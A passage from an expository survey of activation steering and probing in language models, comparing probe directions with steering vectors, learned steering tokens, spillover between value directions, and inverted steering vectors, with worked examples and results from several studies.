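Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tried to find out what a learned word means by asking the model to explain it. They then replaced the word with the explanation in the prompt and checked whether it had the same effect. After they trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, the model listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking the same model for "a lack answer" cut the average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also worked on another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, cutting its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would read "lack" as a request to be brief, so a researcher who judged explanations by how sensible they sounded would have rejected this one.

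The long descriptions in the table are harder to interpret. The model answered twelve questions about each word, and another model condensed the answers into an instruction. But each question also included the usual request with the learned word in it, so the model may have been showing the behavior while describing it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect this happened with the word that produces "like". A word trained to produce wrong answers could also make the model describe that word incorrectly.

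Each embedding began as a copy of an existing word's embedding and seems to keep traces of it after training. The one for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap. The one for short replies began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Probably many embeddings produce the same replies, much as many steering vectors do, and training stops at one that still resembles its starting word. The model's description would then partly reflect the arbitrary choice of that word.

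### Compressing an instruction into one vector

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, train new embeddings from a written instruction instead of a collection of contrasting replies. They run the same frozen model twice on each question, once with an instruction such as "Answer in Spanish" and once with a new token instead. Training adjusts the token's embedding to minimize

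$$L = \text{KL}\big(\, p(y \mid x, \text{instruction}) \;\big\|\; p(y \mid x, \text{token}) \,\big),$$

where the KL divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they match. They wrote ten paraphrases of each instruction and picked one at random for each training example. A token that could reproduce any distribution would then settle on roughly the average of the ten, so the method turns an average prompt-induced shift into a single vector.

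The experiments covered 15 behaviors that a program can check, including the language of the reply, its length in words and its use of capitals. Radevski and colleagues also trained a token that means "and" on pairs of behaviors and tested it on new pairs. In Qwen3-8B, 76.9% of replies met both requirements, compared with 71.8% under written instructions. Replacing the trained token with the ordinary word "and" gave 66.4%, which suggests that the trained token had learned something more general about combining requests. In the six other models given the same test, the tokens and the written instructions scored within three percentage points of each other, and using both was usually best.

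Ordinary activation steering satisfied both requirements in under 2% of replies and mostly produced broken text. This result is weak evidence about steering for traits like honesty, because a fixed vector is poorly suited to exact requirements such as a word count, as Heyman and Vandeputte also found. None of the 15 behaviors is a value, such as fairness. With a token trained on ten wordings of "be fair", the researcher would not have to choose one wording, but the token would still reproduce whatever the model does when told to be fair, including any role-play.

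## Whether probes and steering vectors find the same direction

A probe and a steering vector are both directions in activation space, so researchers can compare them more directly than they could a prompt or a learned word. The two often perform differently. On AxBench, a linear probe and a mean difference detected concepts about equally well, but the mean difference had more than twice the probe's steering score. A model may encode a concept along one direction and respond to changes along another. Or the two directions may describe the same thing in different ways, in which case ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong way to compare them.

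### One concept, two vectors

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the proof behind the claim in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that the different notions coincide. It concerns the model's last step, where the final activation $h$ gives each word $y$ the logit $h \cdot u_y$. The log-odds of two words are then

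$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen})}{p(\text{king})} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}).$$

The difference between the word vectors for "queen" and "king" is a probe, because its dot product with the activation measures how strongly the model predicts "queen" over "king". If the differences for "woman" and "man" and for other such pairs point the same way, their shared direction $g$ is a probe for the whole concept. Unlike a trained probe, $g$ doesn't pick up correlates of the concept in the training texts, because it depends only on the word pairs.

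A steering vector $s$, by contrast, should make "queen" likelier relative to "king" when added to $h$, without changing anything that can vary independently, such as capitalization. If $c$ is the direction from "king" to "King", this means $s \cdot g > 0$ and $s \cdot c = 0$. Suppose $g = (1, 0)$ and $c = (1, 1)$. Adding $g$ itself raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises those of "King" over "king" by 1. Adding $s = (1, -1)$ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "King" over "king" unchanged. The cosine between the probe $g$ and the steering vector $s$ is only 0.71, although both are for the same concept.

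Park and colleagues connect the two with the inner product from the talk, which makes independently variable concepts perpendicular. They call it a causal inner product and write it as $\langle a, b \rangle = a^\top M b$. In the toy case

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives $g^\top M c = 0$, and $Mg = (1, -1)$, which is the steering vector. They prove that this holds generally. If a causal inner product exists and there are enough independent concepts to span the space, multiplying by $M$ turns each concept's probe into its steering vector. In coordinates where the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product, the two are the same vector.

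Finding $M$ this way would require knowing the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that independent concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. For example, knowing that a random word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors is a valid $M$, though not the only one.

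They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, capitalization, sex and pairs of languages. For all but one concept, the word pairs roughly shared a direction. The direction from French to Spanish words separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male–female direction did not. When multiplied by $M$, the male–female direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king".

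This is good evidence for unity, but only at the final activation and for concepts that word pairs can express. An honest reply usually differs from a dishonest one by more than a word, and researchers usually steer in the middle layers, which Park and colleagues did not study. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also argues that the perpendicularity this line of work reports appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. If so, finding that two concepts are perpendicular under $M$ is weak evidence that $M$ captures their meaning. This objection does not apply in the same way to the steering results, since they measure the model's predictions.

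The same research group later found a gap in its own argument. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out that a vector can keep the odds of "King" over "king" fixed and still move probability to an unrelated word. They derive a push that changes the concept while disturbing the rest of the distribution as little as possible. For a probe direction $w$, each small step $\Delta h$ solves

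$$\text{Cov}(u \mid h)\, \Delta h = \varepsilon\, w,$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the step size and the covariance weights each word by its current probability. The conversion from probe to push is again an inverse covariance, but it now changes with the prompt and with every step, so no single steering vector corresponds to the probe.

In Gemma-3-4B, adding a probe direction to turn "maintain" into "maintains" also shifted a lot of probability to words like "to", while the new method shifted it mostly between verb forms. Adding a mean difference of activations often caused little of this leakage too. This fits the theory, because a mean difference is already a displacement between activations, whereas a probe is a rule for scoring them. The guarantee assumes that the probe captures only the concept, and no trained probe is certain to do that.

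Whether probes and steering vectors find the same direction depends partly on what "same" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

### Why they differ in ordinary geometry

In the middle layers, researchers usually compare a probe with a mean difference using ordinary lengths and angles. As the earlier topic example showed, a probe also adjusts for variation within each class, so the two directions can differ even with unlimited data and no confounding attribute.

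Suppose activations have two numbers, and the mean difference between honest and dishonest examples is $\Delta\mu = (2, 0.5)$. Within each class, the numbers vary independently with variances 4 and 0.25, so the covariance matrix is $\Sigma = \text{diag}(4, 0.25)$. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, which means that the classes are one standard deviation apart on both numbers. Both are equally informative, although the first has a difference four times as large. If the activations follow a normal distribution in each class, the best linear detector is

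$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \left(\tfrac{2}{4},\; \tfrac{0.5}{0.25}\right) = (0.5,\; 2),$$

which statisticians call the Fisher discriminant. It puts most of its weight on the second number, where a small difference is reliable. The AUROC of any direction $w$ in this setting is

$$\text{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the detector, the fraction is $2/\sqrt{4} = 1$ and the AUROC is 0.84. For the mean difference, it is $4.25/\sqrt{32.125} = 0.75$ and the AUROC is 0.77. The cosine between the two directions is

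$$\frac{0.5 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{4.25}\,\sqrt{4.25}} = 0.47 .$$

If the model's behavior responds only to movement along the mean difference, pushing along the detector has 47% of the effect of pushing equally far along the mean difference. But the algebra doesn't justify that assumption. If the later layers instead score activations just as the best detector does, pushing along the mean difference has 47% of the effect of pushing equally far along the detector. An experiment is needed to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

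A low cosine also doesn't show that the directions are unrelated. Multiplying the detector by $\Sigma$ gives $(2, 0.5)$, the mean difference, so either direction can be computed from the other if the covariance is known. Park and colleagues use a similar conversion, but with the covariance of word vectors instead of activations.

### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested where between the detector and the mean difference each task works best. They computed a family of directions

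$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and $w_\lambda$ points along the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction turns toward the detector. Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per number. In the worked example, $\tau = 2.125$, and $\lambda = \tau$ gives a direction with an AUROC of 0.79 and a cosine of 0.95 with the mean difference. In a real model, some adjustment of this kind is unavoidable, because there are fewer examples than dimensions and the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

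The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little before the middle. For truthfulness, the directions came from true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The measure of success was how much steering raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the directions came from positive and negative Yelp reviews, and the measure was how much steering favored words like "great" over words like "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

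Comparing directions using pushes of equal length would be unfair if one direction disrupted the model more than another. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured each push's side effect on 200 unrelated sentences, as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push. They compared all directions at the same small side effect, roughly that of a modest push along the mean difference.

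In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, where the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The table shows steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The second figure in each pair comes from a control described below.

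| Concept and model | Best AUROC | Steering at $\lambda = \tau$: original / matched texts | Steering at the selected best $\lambda$: original / matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
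| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

On the original texts, a near-perfect truth detector had only 21% to 64% as much steering effect as the mean difference. No direction in the family steered truthfulness clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better.

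The sentiment result depended heavily on the texts. Detection used the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompts for both tasks, the advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ also became much weaker at steering, though with these texts the best sentiment detectors were at larger values of $\lambda$.

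For truthfulness, matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt. In Gemma, this cut the mean difference's effect to about a third of its previous size, which is the main reason the ratios in that row are high. In all six combinations, including this one, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths, and the same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations. In the exception, an early layer of Llama, the mean difference didn't steer the model at all. The ordering also held when they steered by rotating the activation instead of adding to it, in the four cases where rotation reached the chosen side effect. It was less clear for a third concept, whether the model lacks an answer, which they used to make models abstain.

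These experiments also test the assumption behind the 47% figure, that only movement along the mean difference affects behavior. If so, each direction's steering effect should be predictable from its cosine with the mean difference and the largest push along it that stays within the allowed side effect. At $\lambda = \tau$, the cosines were between 0.25 and 0.46, and the allowed push was 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for the mean difference. Across the family, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was at least 0.91 in every case.

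The assumption was close to correct for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, where the predicted effects at $\lambda = \tau$ were 38% and 33% and the measured effects were 21% and 25%. In Gemma, the predicted effect was 33%, but the measured effect was 64%. The predictions were also too low for sentiment. Movement perpendicular to the mean difference therefore matters in some cases, so the mean difference can't be treated as the only steering direction.

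Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, not far above guessing, yet it steered both. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component that is useful for neither task. An auditor who discarded every direction with a poor detection score would have discarded a working steering vector.

These results have three limitations. The directions come from a formula, and trained logistic probes may behave somewhat differently. The truthfulness directions came from the same benchmark used to test them, though the test questions were different. The tests also measured changes in log-probabilities, which don't always change the model's answer.

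### Moving directions between models

If two models represent honesty in the same way, a direction from one should work in the other after a suitable translation. Probes and steering vectors need different translations, which is another sign that they are different kinds of object.

Suppose model B has the same activations as model A, except that the first number is ten times as large. The steering vector $(1, 1)$ in A corresponds to $(10, 1)$ in B, because the first number has to move ten times as far. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ in A corresponds to one with weights $(0.1, 1)$ in B, because the first number needs a tenth of the weight to give the same output. The steering vector and the probe are therefore identical in A but have a cosine similarity of 0.20 in B.

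If a matrix $M_{A \to B}$ maps activations from A to B, a push $\delta$ becomes $M_{A \to B}\,\delta$. A probe $w$ becomes $M_{B \to A}^\top w$, using the map in the opposite direction. Sadeghi and Becker fitted these maps on 12,800 neutral texts, so they contained no information about which texts were truthful or positive.

Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Translated mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference, and this share was lower than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. When Sadeghi and Becker wrongly translated probes into Gemma as if they were steering vectors, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC.

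The results are not strong enough to conclude that models share directions for reading a concept but not for changing it. AUROC can't exceed 1, which makes large losses in separation look small. On a scale without this ceiling, the translated probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and they did better than steering in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so errors in the maps may explain some of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, and all 12 involve the same three models.

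Two of the cases show that the angle between two vectors can be a poor measure of how similar their effects are. The sentiment mean differences translated from Llama and Qwen into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, but had about 70% of its steering effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath similarly found that quite different vectors can have much the same effect on a trait score.

### Directions for values

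Truthfulness and sentiment have fairly clear labels, unlike the values an audit might examine. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) used 1,255 questions about climate change to look for directions for four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations.

Each value had a logistic probe, trained to tell whether a question involved that value. It also had a contrast direction, the mean difference between activations under a prompt asking the model to adopt a persona with that value and activations under a neutral prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine similarities between probes and their matching contrast directions ranged from 0.01 to 0.09. Two other ways of computing steering directions from contrasting prompts gave cosine similarities in the same range.

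Six of these twelve cosines are larger than chance would usually produce, although Pan and colleagues describe them as no higher than chance. By their estimate, 95% of random pairs in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an absolute cosine below 0.031, and the six exceed that. The cosines are still much smaller than the 0.25 to 0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker found at $\lambda = \tau$.

The two directions probably differ because the probe detects whether a *question* raises an issue of social justice, while the contrast direction captures what happens when the model is told to *emphasize* social justice. These could require separate representations. Sadeghi and Becker computed both ends of their family of directions from the same labeled examples, so their results are better evidence about detection and steering themselves.

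Pan and colleagues also call the probe directions "causally inert", meaning that adding them doesn't change the model's behavior. To measure this, they asked a judge model which of two replies, one steered and one not, placed more emphasis on each value. The target effect is how often the steered reply won on the value they were steering toward, counting ties as half a win. Spillover is its average win rate on the other three values. The net steering effect is the target effect minus the spillover, so it is zero if steering only makes the model more opinionated about everything.

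| Direction | Llama-3.2-3B: target | Llama-3.2-3B: spillover | Llama-3.2-3B: net effect | Llama-3.1-8B: net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Contrast | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Contrast, corrected for overlap | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points | 4.0 points |

In the smaller model, the probe steered as well as the uncorrected contrast direction, so if the probe is inert, the contrast direction is too. The description of the probe as inert fits the larger model better, and the cosines come from that model. But the contrast direction barely worked there either, and a difference of 1.1 points over 100 questions is too small to show that one kind of direction controls the model and the other doesn't.

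### Spillover between values

The contrast directions have a clear advantage after correcting for their overlap. In the 3B model, their pairwise cosines ranged from 0.54 to 0.87, while those of the probes were at most 0.21 in absolute value. Pan and colleagues attribute the overlap to a general shift toward opinionated writing that all the persona prompts share. As a result, pushing toward one value also pushes toward the others.

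If two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, a push of 1 along $d_1$ also moves the activation by 0.8 along $d_2$. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues put all the dot products $d_i \cdot d_j$ in a matrix $G$ and multiply the requested amounts by its inverse. A request for the first value only becomes

$$G^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}2.78\\-2.22\end{pmatrix}.$$

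The push $2.78\,d_1 - 2.22\,d_2$ moves the activation by exactly 1 along $d_1$ and by 0 along $d_2$.

The correction raised the net steering effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points in the 3B model, and it helped with every type of contrast direction in the other models tested. Telling the model to emphasize the value, without steering, gave 16.9 points, which was not significantly different from corrected steering alone. Combining the two gave 27.7. All of these scores depend on judge models, whose ratings agreed closely on the averages but only moderately on individual pairs of replies.

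Most of the correction's gain came from weakening the other values. The target effect rose by 1.6 points, while spillover fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. If the correction had not affected the other values, spillover would have been near 50%. So a push with no component along the direction for social justice can still make a reply less concerned with social justice.

Park and colleagues' argument suggests why. A push leaves a concept unchanged only if it is perpendicular to the direction along which the model *reads* that concept, as $s$ was to $c$ in the example with capital letters. Pan and colleagues made their pushes perpendicular to the other values' contrast directions, which are steering vectors. The two requirements are the same only if the later layers read a value along the direction that steers it.

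## Why pushing on a readable concept can do nothing, or do the opposite

A direction can detect a concept almost perfectly and still do nothing when researchers add it to the activations, as happened in Jayabahu's lying model. The best detector and the mean difference are different directions, which explains some of these failures but not why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva explain this variation by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors.

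### Three factors in the effect of a push

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model currently gives to token $i$. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the token is on a list of words that express the concept, and 0 otherwise. The total probability of the listed words, $\sum_i r_i p_i$, measures how strongly the model expresses the concept. Adding a small vector $v$ to an activation changes the logits by about $\Delta z = Jv$, where $J$ is again the Jacobian. Differentiating the softmax gives the change in each probability:

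$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big).$$

A token therefore becomes likelier only if its logit rises by more than the average, where each token counts in proportion to its current probability. Adding up the changes for the words on the list gives

$$\sum_i r_i\,\Delta p_i \approx \sum_i p_i r_i\,\Delta z_i - \Big(\sum_i p_i r_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big) = \text{Cov}_p(r, Jv),$$

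the covariance between the word list and the logit changes. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\text{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}} .$$

Capacity measures how much the push changes the model's output in any way. It is low if the vector has little or no effect on the later layers. It is also low if the vector raises the logits of all likely tokens equally, because softmax cancels a uniform shift.

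Responsiveness depends only on the context. If the listed words have a total probability of $q$, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is largest at $q = 0.5$. It is close to zero when the model would almost never or almost always use the words. Zeng and colleagues encountered the second case, a ceiling effect, with empathy.

Alignment ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the logits that rise belong to the concept's words.

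Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, only the second of which expresses the concept, and a push changes their logits by $(-1, 1, 0)$. If the probabilities are $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the average logit change is $-0.6 + 0.3 = -0.3$. The second token's logit change is 1.3 above this average, so its probability rises by $0.3 \times 1.3 = 0.39$. If the probabilities are instead $(0.89, 0.01, 0.1)$, the average is $-0.88$ and the second token's probability rises by $0.01 \times 1.88 \approx 0.019$, about twenty times less. The table also includes a push that changes the logits by $(2, 1, 0)$.

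| Logit change | Probabilities | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1, 1, 0)$ | $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| $(-1, 1, 0)$ | $(0.89, 0.01, 0.1)$ | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.019 |
| $(2, 1, 0)$ | $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ | 0.67 | 0.46 | −0.49 | −0.15 |

In the last row, the push raises the concept's logit but makes the concept less likely, because it raises the logit of a more probable competitor by twice as much.

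These effects are slopes, so they hold for small pushes. At full strength, the exact changes in the first two rows are 0.42 and 0.05, which differ by a factor of about eight. In a real model, $J$ also varies with the prompt, so even the logit changes would differ between contexts.

### How much each factor matters

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. At any point in a text, only a small part of activation space affected the output. They summarized the spread of this sensitivity as an effective number of directions, with a median between 23 and 47, around 1% of the available dimensions. These directions varied with the context. For vectors of equal length, mean differences had a median capacity 26% higher than linear probes and 90% higher than random directions. This is one reason mean differences tend to steer better than probes.

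To test responsiveness, they examined which tokens gained probability while the text remained fluent. About 94.5% of the gains went to tokens that were already among the likeliest 2.5%, and random vectors showed the same pattern. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because 2.5% of Gemma's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens, which normally hold nearly all the probability anyway. Sadeghi and Becker provide better evidence. They steered models toward answering "unknown" and found that wrong answers turned into abstentions far more readily when the model had been uncertain than when it had been confident.

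Alignment varied the most. For each context, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would promote the concept most efficiently. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts were nearly perpendicular in early layers and had a cosine below 0.2 even in late ones. When a direction from one context was used in another, its alignment was at most 40% of that of the second context's own best direction. A fixed steering vector is therefore a compromise between the quite different directions that work best in each context.

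They added each concept's mean-difference vector while the models read 16,000 web passages, then compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor to see how the factors combine. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, making the vector suppress its own concept. When all three factors were low, the vector had no effect.

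The word lists are a weakness of these experiments. With only 243 neutral sentences to rule out tokens, each list must include many words that have nothing to do with the concept. The method is also better suited to a topic than to honesty, which few words express.

The factors also depend on where in the text the push is applied. One experiment pushed toward "green" at each position in turn in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Pushing at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the last position, even though it was seven tokens further from the answer. In longer generations, Shafran and Geva steered only the quarter of positions where the predicted product was highest. This beat steering a random quarter in 19 of 20 settings, by 44%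 on average.

### Probes limited to directions that affect the output

If ordinary probes rely partly on directions that the later layers ignore, a probe that avoids those directions should steer better. Shafran and Geva trained such probes and call them causal probes. For a single activation, the matrix

$$G = J^\top F_p J, \qquad F_p = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top,$$

contains the capacity of every direction, since the capacity of $v$ is $\sqrt{v^\top G v}$. They averaged $G$ over the training texts and the next several output positions, and kept the 128 directions with the greatest capacity. They then trained a logistic probe in the usual way, but after each step projected its weights back onto those directions.

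The causal probes steered better than ordinary ones in every model, with median improvements of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Their median detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. So most of the information a probe uses for detection lies in directions the output depends on, and a small remainder helps detection but hinders steering. However, the causal probes often only matched the mean difference, so they offer little new to someone who only wants to steer. They are more useful to an auditor who wants one direction for both monitoring and intervention.

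Models that process images show a similar gap between reading and steering. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) found that one method for reading concepts from image tokens was "remarkably poor at steering".

### Vectors that suppress what they detect

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors whose negative alignment doesn't average out over many prompts. They studied the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. The concepts were truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and myopia (preferring immediate rewards). For each head, they computed the mean difference between answers with and without the concept, and kept the heads whose mean difference had an AUROC of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness. They then steered each head separately at more than 40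 strengths.

Torop and colleagues call a vector inverted if it detects the concept well, but adding more of it steadily lowers the concept's score and subtracting it raises the score. One such vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding more of it made the answers less wealth-seeking. They found inverted vectors for all 15 pairs of model and concept, selecting the three strongest for each pair on one set of questions and confirming them on another. Because they selected the strongest cases, these 45 examples show that inverted vectors exist, but not how common they are.

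In Braun and colleagues' experiments, most of the vectors that had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions separated the two classes poorly. Inverted vectors separate the classes well but have the opposite effect on average, so reversing their sign corrects them.

A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose the amount of a concept in the text is $c$, two heads both output $c$, and a later layer computes twice the second head's output minus the first's. In ordinary text the result is $2c - c = c$, and the first head is a perfect detector of the concept. But adding 1 to the first head's output alone lowers the result by 1. The later layer uses that output as a correction, much as the probe in the earlier topic example gave a negative weight to a number unrelated to honesty.

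Real heads may not work this way, but Torop and colleagues did find a matching pattern in later layers. After steering one head, they measured how the projection on the concept's direction changed in later heads that also detect the concept:

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\text{average change in } h_{\text{later}} \cdot v_{\text{later}}}{\text{usual standard deviation of } h_{\text{later}} \cdot v_{\text{later}}} .$$

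They calculated how quickly $\kappa_\alpha$ rises with the strength $\alpha$ and averaged this slope over the later heads. Adding an ordinary vector generally made later heads register more of the concept, while an inverted one made them register less. The averaged slope distinguished the 45 inverted vectors from 45 ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.91. They took this measurement at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, so it takes much less compute than generating and judging replies. Torop and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic and don't claim that it explains the inversion.

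They then used it to improve inference-time intervention, a 2023 method that steers many heads at once, choosing those that best detect the concept and pushing them all in its direction. Reversing the sign for heads with a negative slope improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. In Gemma, 71% of answers were truthful without steering. The original method left this at 71% when used to promote truthfulness and raised it to 75% when used to suppress truthfulness. With the corrected signs, the figures were 82% and 65%. Some reports that a concept can't be steered may therefore come from steering heads whose effects opposed each other.

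### Mistakes that a probe can find but steering doesn't fix

In applied settings, researchers usually hope that a probe for some failure will also give them a way to correct it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this on medical exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Liu targeted errors called overthinking, in which the model gets a question right in at least six of ten attempts but reasons its way to a wrong answer in another. The model evidently has the knowledge it needs, so these errors should be among the easiest to correct.

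One probe distinguished overthinking from other errors 71.6% of the time, where always guessing the more common class would score 66.7%. Another separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Liu tried 29 ways of steering on 1,273 test questions, and no targeted method reliably improved accuracy. Adding the vector for the type of error the model seemed to be making changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering with the more accurate probe raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, and a stronger push lowered it by 3.8 points.

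By Liu's measure, 88% of the difference between correct answers and each type of error was common to all types. Adding this common vector, which points from wrong answers toward correct ones, cut accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations cut it by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions one at a time raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu suggests that the overthinking direction either overlaps with computation the model needs for answering or is part of that computation, but the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

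Timing may also matter. The probe read the last token of a finished answer. At the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason, a probe predicted the coming error with only 54.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A push during generation therefore acts before most of the signal exists. The signal still helped decide which answers to trust. When the model withheld the 40% of answers that a correctness probe rated lowest, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

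*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more general explanation for results in question answering. It proposes that directions labeled "correct", "safe" or "biased" arise from differences in how the model distributes probability over its own answers. If so, steering along such a direction would affect correctness only to the extent that the labels happen to match that distribution.

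### A null result on risk

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied the realization effect from behavioral economics, which is that people tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper, such as a fallen share they haven't sold, and less risk after a loss they have realized. The paper computed the mean difference in Gemma 3 4B's activations between prompts that described an outcome as realized and prompts that described it as still open. On new pairs of prompts, the realized version projected higher onto this difference 91% of the time. On prompts that asked for a wager or an investment choice, the figure was 81%.

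They then steered 648 of the choice prompts. Wagers could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and the median change was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they pushed toward "realized" or toward "open". If the direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects.

Even so, this is weak evidence that a model can represent a concept without the concept controlling its behavior. In the experiments without steering, responses pooled from 25 models didn't match the human pattern. If the status of a loss has no consistent effect on Gemma's wagers, changing how Gemma represents that status shouldn't affect them either, even if the vector captures the concept perfectly. A fairer test is whether steering changes how the model classifies a loss. Walsh and Barkett tried this. Steering in one direction raised the share of prompts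 classified as "realized" from 14% to 20%, and steering in the other lowered it to 12%. Their setup repeated the instruction in some of these prompts, so they treat the result only as a diagnostic. But the small shift suggests that the steering was too weak to test the effect on wagers.

### Which parts of a probe affect the answer

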